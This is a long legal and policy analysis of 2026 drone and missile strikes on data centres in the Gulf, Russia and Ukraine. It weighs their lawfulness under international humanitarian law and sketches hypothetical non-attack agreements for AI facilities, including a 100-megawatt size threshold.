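Ukraine aimed to disrupt Russian military planning and communications, according to an article reposted by the Armenian site Mitk. It also pointed out that Russia had attacked Ukrainian digital infrastructure first. An unnamed senior official familiar with the operation said Ukraine wanted to show it could do the same to Russia. Retaliation does not legally justify the strikes, because Protocol I, which binds both countries, forbids reprisals against civilian objects. Ukraine has to justify them by what the data centres were doing for the Russian army.

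### Whether an Amazon site was a lawful target

To treat either of the two Amazon buildings in the UAE as a military objective, Iran first had to show that its enemies' armed forces were using that building or were going to. Amazon has a share in the Pentagon's main cloud contract, but Just Security argues that a contract with the company is not enough, because the particular building must serve the military.

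There is little public evidence about whether the data centres had military uses. The United States generally requires cloud contractors to keep its data inside the country or on its own bases. An Air Force contractor told DefenseScoop that Amazon keeps all classified and sensitive government operations in the United States, though other contractors' data might have been in the Gulf buildings. AI tools respond faster when the servers are close to the user, so Just Security thinks the Gulf sites were more likely to have run military AI than to have stored military files, if they did either. Use by the Emirati military would count as well, since Iran's attacks had started an armed conflict with the UAE.

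The second condition is a definite military advantage. According to Just Security, destroying the building would undoubtedly have met this condition if American forces in the region did rely on it. If Iran only suspected this, the expected advantage was speculative and therefore did not qualify.

In cases of doubt, an attacker must presume that a site is in civilian use, a rule the Pentagon's manual also contains. Commanders are never completely certain, so Just Security treats the certainty required as a matter of degree that depends partly on how much civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong. Wrongly attacking a commercial cloud would harm a great many customers, so an attacker should need good evidence of military use. An attack meant to find out what a building is used for would fail this test outright.

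On the public evidence, the strikes on the Emirati sites were probably unlawful. Just Security does not give a final verdict, because Iran might have had intelligence it has not published. Moffet and Travers consider the strikes likely war crimes. A prosecutor would probably struggle to prove that, since a commander who honestly believed the Pentagon used the building did not intend to attack a civilian object.

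The Bank Sepah strike raises a different problem. The bank had absorbed several banks owned by Iran's armed forces, so its servers may well have handled soldiers' pay. The United States accepts attacks on some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, but the ICRC and most other governments want targets to have a closer connection to the fighting.

### When military and civilian servers share a building

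Suppose the Pentagon did use some servers in the Amazon building, while banks and shops used the rest. Under the American and Israeli interpretation of the law, Iran could then ignore the damage to the banks' and shops' servers when defending the strike.

In the ICRC's view, Iran would have to take the civilian servers into account, but Just Security limits this duty to servers the attacker could identify as purely civilian. Cloud companies do not publish which customers use which data hall, and they move work between buildings. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even the providers may not know what a given site supports. The ICRC's view would therefore protect civilian customers much better if companies kept military work separate.

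Both views count foreseeable physical harm outside the building, and Moffet and Travers point out that water, transport and hospitals may depend on the same data centres. They also argue that an attack on a shared building risks being indiscriminate, because a drone can't pick out the military servers. That argument would rule out nearly every strike on a commercial cloud, and it is hard to reconcile with the dominant view that military use makes the entire building a target. Their point about water and hospitals is stronger, because such harm could make a strike disproportionate on either view.

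### Backup copies and lost data

Just Security holds that backups reduce the military advantage of a strike, because the army can keep working from the copies. UNIDIR holds that lawyers should disregard backups when judging whether a data centre offers a military advantage. Both positions can be right if backups are relevant to proportionality but not to whether the building is a military objective.

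Backups protect less well against a series of strikes. The attacks on Yandex disrupted so much because they came faster than the company could move its work elsewhere. Some governments, including Britain's, judge the military advantage of an attack as a whole, and an attacker might argue that three strikes in four days were one attack. Keeping copies abroad is safer, but UNIDIR warns that an enemy determined to destroy them would have to strike a country outside the war. Russia, for example, would have to attack NATO members to reach MiroHost's reserve servers.

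Files are much easier to duplicate than thousands of scarce AI chips. For this reason, according to Just Security, damaging a centre with advanced chips for military AI could bring a considerable advantage. If an army uses one data centre full of AI chips and another that stores copies of its records, the first is usually the more valuable target.

Lawyers also dispute whether data is an "object" in the legal sense. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual thought it was not, because nobody can see or touch it. The ICRC has objected that deleting essential civilian records can hurt people more than destroying physical things. The dispute matters for permanent losses like Amazon's. If data is an object, the loss of a company's only copy of its accounts counts as civilian damage, at least on the ICRC's view of shared buildings. If it isn't, the attacker has to consider only damage to the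 servers and any physical harm that follows from losing the records.

Treating data as an object would not always help civilians. UNIDIR notes that military data could then be a lawful target in its own right, and an attacker might bomb the building that houses it.

### The Russian and Ukrainian strikes

Russia's claims about Ukrainian data centres are more specific than Iran's were in March, but no independent evidence has confirmed them. Some may well be true, since RUSI notes that Ukraine runs Delta, its battlefield management system, on a public cloud. But many telecoms companies supply the army with fast internet, and if that justified an attack, much of the country's network would become a target.

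Russia also had to weigh an unusually direct harm to civilians, the loss of warnings about incoming missiles and drones, which Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said the networks carry. People who do not get a warning may not reach a shelter, so a foreseeable loss of warnings counts in the proportionality assessment, unlike interrupted television.

Ukraine's strikes are open to similar objections. Mitk's article quotes Joseph Jarnecki, a researcher at RUSI, as saying the strikes probably broke international humanitarian law. Kubo Mačák, an expert on that law, was more cautious and said there could be grounds for attacking a centre that stored military intelligence or powered military AI. The Kyiv Independent's *Russian companies seek foreign data center capacity after Ukrainian strikes* reports that Russia's military AI programmes usually run separately from commercial ones but share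 some computing resources, chips and specialists with them. Military use of the Yandex sites is therefore plausible but unproven. Sberbank's site was still under construction, so Ukraine would need to show that the armed forces were going to use it.

Putin may have weakened the legal protection of Russian data centres with an order on 2 November. It requires private operators to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for Russian "information resources" and to hand it over within 24 hours if the state asks. Ukraine could argue that every large Russian data centre now has a potential state use, but this would be a weak justification for an attack. State use can be civilian, as with a tax office, and a site is not a military objective just because the army might use it one day.

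### Who condemned the strikes

After the September strikes, Zelensky said that for Russia "all ordinary life is simply a target", and asked the world to respond. Sybiha called the data centres crucial civilian infrastructure, not a military target. About two weeks later, Ukraine attacked Yandex, whose data centres ordinary Russians used much as ordinary Ukrainians used the ones Russia had struck.

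Few governments that were not under attack seem to have condemned strikes on data centres as such, and the Security Council does not appear to have singled out those strikes either. UNIDIR asked only that governments and companies discuss the protection of shared infrastructure in the UN's new Global Mechanism on cyber security.

### Which sites did AI work

Most of the damaged buildings were ordinary cloud, hosting or telecoms facilities. The clearest exceptions were in Russia.

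| Site | Ordinary work | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | Cloud services for business and government | Possible, but no public evidence of military AI |
| Bank Sepah, Tehran | Banking | None reported |
| Ukrainian data centres | Internet access, hosting and television | None reported |
| Yandex, Sasovo | Cloud services | Two of the company's three supercomputers |
| Yandex, Kaluga and Vladimir | Cloud services | The third supercomputer, at one of the two |
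| Sberbank, Balakovo | None yet, since it was under construction | Planned as an AI hub |
| VKontakte, St Petersburg | Social network | None reported |

The Yandex supercomputers use Nvidia A100s, American chips that sanctions make difficult for Russia to replace. Russia was well behind in AI before the strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that Russia trailed the United States and China by as much as three to five years, and expects the strikes to have little effect on the global competition. *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (The Moscow Times, 2026) notes that the industry was already short of chips and electricity. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, however, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia far behind in the AI race.

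None of these sites was a frontier training cluster. The three Yandex machines had fewer than 4,000 A100s between them when they entered the world rankings in 2021. The Intercept reports that Anthropic built its Claude models partly with 500,000 chips in an Amazon data centre in Indiana. It adds that the American military reportedly used Claude to speed up its air strikes on Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that the Indiana site could be a lawful target if it was currently training the model for military operations, for instance by improving how it classifies objects.

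## Which AI facilities a non-attack agreement could cover

Whether the Indiana site used to train Claude is a lawful target depends on what its chips are being used for at the time of the attack. India and Pakistan avoided that kind of question in their 1988 non-attack agreement by listing the types of nuclear installation it covered, regardless of their purpose. Two governments could do the same for AI facilities, but they would first have to agree on which buildings to include.

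As of December 2026, no government is known to have proposed a non-attack agreement for AI facilities. The published proposals are more general. Inverarity (2026), in *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat*, calls for an international legal framework to protect data centres and seabed cables. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, holds that data centres should not count as lawful targets. Buzatu (2026), in *Bombing Clouds*, wants governments, companies and civil society to work out how the law applies when military AI runs on private clouds. Her model is the Montreux Document of 2008, in which 17 states restated the existing law on private military companies without adding obligations. American officials wanted to talk to China about stopping AI-linked cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, but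 neither government is known to have suggested that they spare each other's data centres. The options and draft clauses below are therefore hypothetical, except where they come from a named proposal.

### Four ways to draw the line

| What the agreement covers | Who gains protection | How someone could cheat | What governments must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | Everyone who uses one, including armies | The host moves military computing into commercial buildings | Almost nothing |
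| Civilian-only sites | Banks, hospitals, businesses and their customers | The host hides military work, or the attacker claims to have found some | Who uses each building |
| Frontier training clusters above a set size | A few AI companies and the countries that host them | The host shelters army servers on a large campus, or leaves a secret campus off the list | Locations and power capacity |
| Sites under international inspection | Any operator that admits inspectors | The host does forbidden work between visits or at an undeclared site | The chips, and something about what they compute |

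A ban on attacking any data centre would be the easiest to state, and would have protected the banks and taxi apps that went down in 2026. But armies would have to give up targets they can now lawfully attack, and an enemy could protect its command computers by renting space from Amazon. Negotiators would also have to define a data centre, which can be one floor of an office block or a server room in a barracks. SMEX makes its position conditional on a "firewall" between military and civilian uses, and says governments and companies must take precautions so that data centres do not become lawful targets. In practice this is close to protecting only civilian sites.

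The general law already protects civilian sites, so an agreement limited to them would mainly help settle doubts about which sites are civilian. A host might certify a building as civilian and let an outside auditor check the customer list. But such an agreement would leave out much of the AI industry. Buzatu records that OpenAI, Meta and Google all loosened their limits on military use in 2024 and 2025, and a company that sells a model to an army has probably trained it on the same chips as its other products.

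A size threshold, like the 1988 agreement, avoids the question of what a facility is used for, and it covers few enough sites for two governments to list. But it mostly protects AI companies, and the people who lost services in 2026 were mostly customers of ordinary cloud providers.

Inspection would require an agency that does not exist. The most detailed plan for one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would locate the world's AI chips and monitor their use. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Challenge inspections,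 whistleblowers and checks on power use would help it find hidden chips.

A government could earn protection for a site by admitting these inspectors, much as RES/533 tied protection to IAEA safeguards. Operators would have to reveal more than under any other option, and Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. Their enforcement measures also include disrupting forbidden development "if needed". A non-attack clause would therefore have to specify who decides whether a site has broken the rules, because otherwise each attacker would decide for itself.

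### A 100-megawatt floor

Suppose two countries took the 1988 text and added a minimum size of 100 megawatts (MW). The main clauses might read:

- Neither party will carry out, encourage or join in any action aimed at destroying or damaging an AI facility in the other country.
- An AI facility is a site, or a linked group of sites, whose AI chips and their cooling can draw at least 100 MW. It includes a site under construction.
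- Every 1 January, each party will give the other the location and power capacity of its AI facilities.

To see what 100 MW buys, take Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip, and cooling and electrical losses of about 10 per cent bring that to 1.4. A 100 MW site could therefore run about 71,000 of them. Each can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, but large runs typically achieve only about 40 per cent of the peak, partly because chips have to wait for each other's results:

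71,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.8 × 10^19 operations a second

5 × 10^26 ÷ (2.8 × 10^19) ≈ 1.8 × 10^7 seconds, or nearly seven months

Outside analysts estimate that training the largest models of 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the floor would cover sites able to train a model on that scale.

The cooling figure affects the answer only moderately. If cooling and losses added 30 per cent, the site would hold about 60,000 chips and take eight months. The type of chip matters more. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, needs roughly 2 kilowatts per chip but does about 2.5 times as much work, which cuts the time to under four months. If the floor were fixed in megawatts, the smallest sites it admitted would therefore become more powerful as chips improved. The parties could put the number in an annex and revise it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book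 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, handles many of its details this way and describes its thresholds as best guesses.

The floor would be much too high for the kind of agreement Scher and colleagues want. A 100 MW site could complete a run of 10^24 operations, the limit they propose, in about ten hours. About 140 H100s drawing 0.2 MW could do it in seven months, and many ordinary server rooms are that large.

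Colossus 2, the campus that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, easily qualifies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated its power capacity at about 946 MW in September 2026 and ranked it as the largest AI data centre in operation.

It is harder to tell whether the Amazon sites in the UAE would qualify, because no capacity figure for them is public. Abuwasel (2026), in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, reports that the strikes disabled much of two of Amazon's three "availability zones" in the country, each of which is one or more buildings. A conventional data centre covers around 100,000 square feet, according to Mint's *Decoded*. At typical densities, a building that size would have a capacity of 15 to 25 MW, which is far below the threshold, although a whole zone might reach it. However, the draft counts only AI chips, so even a whole zone would probably fall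 short.

No Yandex site has close to enough AI chips to qualify. The company's three supercomputers had fewer than 4,000 A100s in total, which would draw about 4 MW and take about 30 years to complete the same training run.

The floor would therefore have protected few if any of the data centres that armies hit in 2026, just as the thresholds drafted in Geneva would have done little to protect the reactors that states had bombed. Stargate UAE would qualify if its developers built anything near the 5,000 MW that Abuwasel gives for the original plan. But a pact between the United States and Iran would not cover it, because the pact would protect only sites "in the other country" and Stargate UAE is in a third. Iran is also not known to have a site large enough to qualify, so it would give up targets without gaining protection for any known site of its own. The United States and China both have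 very large sites, so they are better candidates.

The third-country problem also arises outside the Gulf. Israeli military intelligence reportedly kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until the company cut off its access in 2025 (Just Security). Two enemies could agree not to attack such servers in neutral states, but to protect every facility either of them used abroad, they would have to tell each other where those facilities were.

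### What a list would add

A list of coordinates would give an enemy little help in finding large AI campuses such as Colossus 2. These campuses are costly to conceal, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes, and commercial satellites photograph them regularly.

Lists would add formal notice of which sites are covered. After the fighting of May 2025, an Indian air marshal said he had not known what was in the Kirana Hills. A government could not say this about a building on a list it had received. The list would also distinguish AI sites from cloud data centers and cryptocurrency mines, which can look alike from above. Satellite images would help each side check that the list was complete, since either could ask why a campus visible from space was missing. India and Pakistan cannot check for underground stores this way.

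The coordinates would have to be much more precise than those India and Pakistan exchanged in 1999, which located a site only to within several kilometres, because dozens of data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, stand within that distance of each other. A cautious government would leave out detailed plans of the transformers and cooling equipment, which would help an attacker much more than coordinates would.

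Painted signs would be of little use on a campus that everyone can recognise, but marking could matter more for software. The ICRC has been working since 2020 on a digital emblem, a signal to would-be attackers that a computer system belongs to a hospital or humanitarian organisation (ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*). Swissinfo reports that a prototype exists. The technical draft *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) defines such emblems broadly enough to cover any asset that some set of rules protects, so engineers could adapt them to AI facilities once rules protected those facilities. A hacker can use an emblem to identify one hospital's files in a shared cloud and leave them alone, but a drone strike would destroy the marked servers along with the rest.

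### Power, cooling, code and staff

Damage to the power or cooling equipment can shut down a data centre without harming the servers, so a ban that covered only the server halls would be easy to get around. The parties could extend the ban to everything inside the site's fence without much difficulty. Equipment outside the fence would be harder to cover, because the same substation may supply an AI campus, a city and an arms factory. Shared substations pose the same problem for protecting Ukraine's reactors.

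As a compromise, an agreement could protect equipment that serves only the listed site and leave the shared grid to the general law. Brookings notes that American developers increasingly build dedicated power plants for their data centres. Colossus 2, for instance, uses gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, which the agreement would cover. Leaving out the shared grid is easier to justify for a data centre than for a reactor, because a training cluster that loses power simply stops working.

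The phrase "any action aimed at" damage would cover malware that wrecked a cooling system, but it might not cover code that wiped a half-trained model, since nothing physical would break. UNIDIR (2026) reports that after more than a decade of talks, states still disagree about what counts as an "attack" in cyberspace and whether data is an "object". The drafters could avoid both words and forbid any operation that disables a listed site or deletes or alters the data it stores. The text should mention alteration because an intruder might corrupt a model during training without anyone noticing.

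Unlike an attack, copying a model leaves the site undamaged, and neither the United States nor China is likely to stop spying on the other's AI companies. But a pact that tolerated espionage would lead to disputes, because an operator that finds an intruder can't easily tell whether the aim was theft or sabotage.

The 1988 text does not mention staff. UNIDIR notes that data centre workers are civilians, who lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and that it is unsettled whether running a site with military customers could count as direct participation. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* expresses doubt that Russia or Iran would respect the distinction. An agreement could ban attacks on anyone because of their work at a listed facility. The ban would have to apply off-site too, because attackers in Iran and at Energodar killed people at home or on the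 road. It would still not cover most AI researchers, who rarely work in the data centre where their models train.

### What the host would owe

A government that agrees not to attack certain buildings will want the other side to keep its armed forces out of them. The law already requires feasible precautions to protect civilians from the effects of attacks, and Just Security describes three for data centres. An army can stay out of buildings that serve civilians. If it needs a commercial provider, it can keep its data physically separate, for example in the self-contained modular data centres that Amazon offers the Pentagon. If it can't separate the data, it can at least avoid buildings that hold health or banking records.

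What counts as "feasible" depends partly on military success, which gives a government plenty of room to refuse. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it chips and storage that state-owned data centres could not provide. UNIDIR asks whether the duty requires strict physical separation but does not answer. An agreement could settle the question by making separation a condition of protection. Generals might resist, because an enemy may hesitate to attack a data centre that also serves hospitals, while one that houses only military computers is a clear target.

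Hosts can also choose where to build. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, argue that peacetime decisions about location may determine how much danger civilians face in wartime. ICRC's *Before the fighting begins* (2026) likewise urges governments to plan military objectives with civilians in mind. Governments have more freedom in where they put training clusters than ordinary cloud data centres because, as Brookings points out, training depends far less on location. A government could therefore keep its training clusters away from air bases and hostile neighbours.

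*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) recommends spreading data centres out. That makes each strike less damaging, but it can leave sites below an agreement's minimum size. A company that divided a 300 MW cluster into four 75 MW sites would lose protection for all of them unless the agreement counted linked sites together, as the draft above does.

UNIDIR wants governments to agree with cloud companies on who is responsible for what, and says that firms supplying armies should assess the risk of attack as arms makers do. Operators can put screens around generators and ventilation units, or hang nets that hinder aerial reconnaissance. But aviation law generally forbids them to jam or shoot down drones without official permission, according to Scientific American. Active defence would usually fall to the state, and a non-attack agreement would need to make an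 exception for anti-aircraft guns beside a campus, similar to the one Article 56 makes for guards at a reactor.

The host's promise to keep military work out would be the hardest part to check. Cloud companies move work between buildings out of outsiders' sight, as Buzatu notes, so an audit could be out of date within a day. Inspectors could confirm that an army's servers stood in a separate building with its own power supply, but to confirm a separation that existed only in software, they would need access to the provider's systems and perhaps its customers' data.

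A frontier training cluster is easier to check than a shared cloud data center, because one company may run one job on it for months. But if that company sells the finished model to both the public and an army, inspecting the building won't show whether the work was civilian or military.

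## Whether strikes on AI data centres could become stigmatized

A bombed data centre spreads no radiation, so neighbouring countries and the attacker have far less to fear than they would from a damaged reactor. Since 1980 attackers have spared large working reactors much more reliably than sites that posed little radiation danger. A stigma against striking data centres would need a basis other than fear of contamination, and governments' conduct in 2026 gives little sign of one.

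### What a strike destroys

Ukraine's strikes on Yandex in October 2026 were probably the most disruptive attacks on data centres so far. Udinmwen's *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (2026) reports that Yandex permanently lost 2.84 per cent of its customers' data. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group at Aalto University in Finland, cites a Russian newspaper's estimate that replacing the damaged equipment will take about six months. The table compares these losses with those from Chernobyl, the worst radioactive release from a reactor.

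| | Chernobyl, 1986 | Yandex, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | About 30 within months; up to 4,000 later cancer deaths projected among the most exposed | None reported from the outages |
| People who had to move | About 336,000 | None reported |
| Land under strict controls | About 10,000 square kilometres | None |
| Recovery | Decades | About six months, though some capacity may never return |

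By common industry estimates, a gigawatt of AI data centre costs about $50 billion, chips included, so a strike that wrecked a campus the size of Colossus 2 might destroy $47 billion of capital. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then nearly $190 billion, or about four times as much. The owners of a wrecked campus could also rebuild on the same ground.

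Data centre outages can cross borders. After the Yandex strikes, taxi and food delivery apps failed in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. DIESL found that about 11 per cent of public-sector internet domains in Tajikistan appear to use Yandex for email. According to Abuwasel, many companies with no real presence in the Middle East had been running work through Amazon's Gulf sites without knowing it. But customers can change providers, while people downwind of a reactor have no similar way to avoid the fallout. Yandex's share has fallen since 2022 in every country DIESL tracked except Russia.

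Some outages could injure people. The Yandex failures affected diabetics' glucose monitors, and SMEX warns that hospitals without patient records might make fatal mistakes with medicines. Such deaths could create a stigma more easily than frozen payments could.

### Other differences from nuclear sites

A little over 400 power reactors operate worldwide, and each is easy to recognise. SMEX puts the number of data centres in the Middle East alone at more than 200. Data centres are also harder to treat as a single class. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues that lawyers must assess a data centre's building, servers and data separately. This may be legally sound, but it encourages the kind of arguments about use and circumstances that the taboo on nuclear weapons ruled out. Frontier training clusters are rarer and more distinctive, so a taboo would suit them better, although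 the public depends on them less directly.

India and Pakistan each had nuclear installations that the other could hit. Russia and Ukraine were also both vulnerable to strikes on their data centres. Russia had more to lose because it keeps its data at home, yet it began the systematic strikes. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimates that about 80 per cent of Russia's data centres are in and around Moscow, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026).

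The same article quotes a pro-war Russian blogger who said that both countries had treated data centres as an informal red line until President Putin crossed it. If so, fear of retaliation worked for more than four years and then failed. But one blogger is weak evidence, and Russia had destroyed a Ukrainian government data centre in the first days of the invasion. The United States and China both have huge campuses at risk, so fear might restrain them for longer. Such restraint would be deterrence, which lasts only while each side expects to lose from an exchange of strikes.

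The IAEA's director general called attacks on nuclear sites "taboo", and its inspectors can report on damage. The closest equivalent for data centres is the ICRC. During the Iran war its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, condemned threats against "essential civilian infrastructure and nuclear facilities" (Khaleej Times, *Red Cross chief condemns 'deliberate threats' against civilians in regional war*). The ICRC has also asked governments in the UN's Global Mechanism to better protect civilian digital infrastructure, including data centres (CADE, *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*). But it doesn't inspect data centres, so it can't confirm what they were used for. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, told Euronews (2026) that the Amazon strikes very likely hit purely civilian infrastructure, but acknowledged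 that it is hard to know what military work, if any, the sites did.

Amazon has a weaker claim to peaceful use than most nuclear power companies. It shares the Pentagon's $9 billion cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and it hosts Maven, an American military system, as RUSI points out. Iranian state media justified the March strikes partly by saying that the American military used Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's servers. Amazon's data centres in the Gulf may have had no part in this military work.

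Among nuclear installations, enrichment plants are the closest match to frontier training clusters, because rivals have a motive to attack both and bombing either would endanger few bystanders. Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2025, despite the plants' resident inspectors and decades of IAEA resolutions against such attacks. Training clusters have no equivalent inspectors or resolutions.

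### Places protected for their value to civilians

Attacks on a type of facility can become stigmatized even if the harm does not spread far beyond the target. The law gives hospitals special protection, although shelling one does not endanger people downwind. A hospital loses that protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, and the attacker must normally give a warning first. In October 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. President Obama apologised, and the Pentagon disciplined 16 service members.

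The 1954 Hague Convention protects museums, monuments and other cultural property for their value to humanity, with an exception for "imperative military necessity". In 2016 the International Criminal Court sentenced a member of an Islamist group to nine years in prison for attacking shrines in Timbuktu, Mali.

In 2017, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and other experts, proposed a voluntary norm that nobody should intentionally and substantially damage the "public core" of the internet. This core consists of the shared systems that carry everyone's traffic, such as routing, domain names and undersea cables. The norm might cover a building where many networks connect, but it would hardly cover a training cluster, which could be destroyed without disrupting the public's internet access.

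These precedents support the best case for a stigma. Zhou (2026), an ICRC legal adviser, observes in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* that essential civilian services increasingly depend on digital systems. If hospitals, payments and emergency warnings all run in the cloud, bombing a data centre begins to look like bombing all of them. SMEX's director, Mohamad Najem, says data centres are as strategic as the electric grid or sewage systems.

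The example of the power grid also makes a stigma seem less likely. Civilians depend on electricity at least as much as on the cloud, yet Russia has openly bombed Ukraine's power system for years. Civilian dependence increases the harm an attacker must weigh, but also the pressure a strike puts on the enemy's population, which was probably one of Iran's motives in the Gulf. Hospitals differ from data centres because they treat the wounded of both sides and contribute nothing to the fighting, whereas a cloud company may be selling to the enemy's army. Even so, armies have attacked hospitals many times in the past decade. The ICRC's *Attacks on the medical mission* (2026) warns against "permissive interpretations" of the narrow exceptions to their protection.

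### The digital emblem

To use the ICRC's digital emblem, a hospital or aid organisation attaches a digitally signed mark to a server, a network address or a set of files, and a recognised authority vouches for it. An attacker's software looks for the mark and checks the signature before doing any damage. The check must not reveal the attacker's presence, or few attackers would make it.

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, are working on a common format for digital emblems. Their charter, IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, names the emblems of the Red Cross movement and the Blue Shield for cultural property, and leaves room for others. The work started late because delegates disagreed about how many kinds of organisation should qualify, according to Ermert's report from a meeting in Dublin, *DIEM*. The requirements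 were due for final review by the end of November 2025 but were still a draft in July 2026. That month the ICRC launched the second phase of the Digital Emblem Project (Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026)). A related report, supported by Saudi Arabia and Microsoft, is due from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU) in January 2028, according to ITU's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*.

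An emblem only marks a protection that already exists, and an attacker would learn very little from seeing one on every commercial server. An emblem could be more useful for hospital records in a commercial cloud. A commander who knew that a building held marked records could not claim to be unaware of the harm to patients. But the mark would need to show which building held the records at the time of the strike.

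### The four signs of stigma in 2026

Governments ashamed of an attack usually deny or excuse it, but Iran and Ukraine have spoken openly about strikes on data centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the Amazon strikes. After the first Yandex strike, President Zelensky said, "We always respond in kind." After the strike on Sberbank, the Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point posted, "You didn't think it would end with Yandex, did you?" The clearest exception to this openness is the Bank Sepah strike in Tehran, which Georgia Tech could attribute only tentatively.

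Russia evidently expected an attack on a hospital to disgrace it, but not attacks on data centres. In July 2024 it denied hitting Kyiv's largest children's hospital and blamed a Ukrainian air defence missile, but in 2026 it announced its strikes on Kyiv's data centres and joked about a "digital detox".

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all gave military reasons for their strikes, so they recognised the general rule against attacking civilian objects. None of them suggested that a data centre deserves more protection than a warehouse, and Ukraine's campaign against warehouses shows that even the general rule can weaken. In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian drones hit more than twenty warehouses belonging to the online retailer Wildberries. Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* (2026) describes how Ukraine first said that particular warehouses supplied drone parts,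 then defended the campaign as "long-range sanctions" on the company. The article warns that with enough repetition such targeting becomes "habitual", and that later belligerents can borrow the argument. Iran's list of American technology sites, organised largely by company, already reflects similar reasoning.

Third parties condemned the strikes selectively. Ukraine denounced Russia's attacks and then carried out its own, and few governments outside the wars objected to either. Independent experts were more consistent, criticising both Iran's strikes and Ukraine's. Legal expert Kubo Mačák rejected one popular defence of the Yandex strikes, that hosting propaganda bots makes a data centre a lawful target (UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*).

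The main consequence Russia faced for its campaign was retaliation, which is normal in war and isn't evidence of stigma. In the Gulf, some of the consequences fell on the countries that Iran attacked. The British operator Pure DC paused its investments in the region after damage to one of its sites in the UAE. No government is known to have imposed sanctions specifically for an attack on a data centre.

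Military planners do not seem to be giving up the option of striking data centres either. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, the strategist Phillips O'Brien expects armies to regard data centres as legitimate targets from now on, with attacks on them even in conflicts short of war. Russian officials are preparing for more attacks, and the governor of Kemerovo, a Siberian coal region, proposed moving data centres into disused open-pit mines.

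### Whether shock could still produce a norm

It is early to judge whether strikes on AI data centres will become stigmatized, because norms often form after the conduct they condemn. Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres in April 1915, and Britain retaliated with gas five months later. States agreed a treaty against using gas in war in 1925. Opinion on nuclear weapons also changed slowly. In autumn 1945 more than 90 per cent of Americans supported some form of atomic attack on Japan, and support for the bombings has since halved, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. In 1946 there were few signs of the nuclear taboo that Tannenwald later described.

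Shock at a form of attack can also wear off. German submarines outraged Americans by sinking passenger ships in 1915, and governments agreed in the 1930s to restrict such attacks. In the Second World War Germany, Britain and the United States all sank merchant ships without warning. The bombing of Guernica caused an outcry in 1937, and by 1945 air forces were burning whole cities. Submarines and bombers were too useful to give up, whereas gas had proved awkward and easy to defend against. Strikes on data centres look more like submarine and bomber attacks than gas attacks, since ABC News reported that a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage.

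Evidence that a norm is forming would include an attacker denying a strike it had probably carried out, or an attacker's close ally publicly criticising one. Governments that have hit data centres might also endorse a text that specifically mentions these facilities, perhaps in the Global Mechanism. The ICRC has invited governments there to build on talks among more than 100 states and other participants about the laws of war and digital technology. The best evidence would be a record of leaders rejecting a strike as shameful even though their lawyers had approved it. If another war brings open strikes on data centres and other governments again say little, such strikes are more likely becoming normal than stigmatised.

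Surveys offer only indirect evidence, because no survey experiment on military strikes against data centres appears to have been published. *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) reports the closest experiment on nuclear sites, which asked British and American adults whether to attack the nuclear facilities of a country that was developing a bomb. Support was 11 to 13 percentage points lower when the country was a democracy. The experiment did not test whether respondents objected more to striking a reactor than to striking another target.

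Research on nuclear weapons suggests that public aversion to using them can be fragile. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which people who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected deaths of American troops rose. Schwartz (2024) notes that such studies usually ask people about their own government, and raises the possibility that the public condemns nuclear use only by foreign governments. A useful experiment on data centres would hold the military gain and the deaths constant, and vary the target and the attacker.

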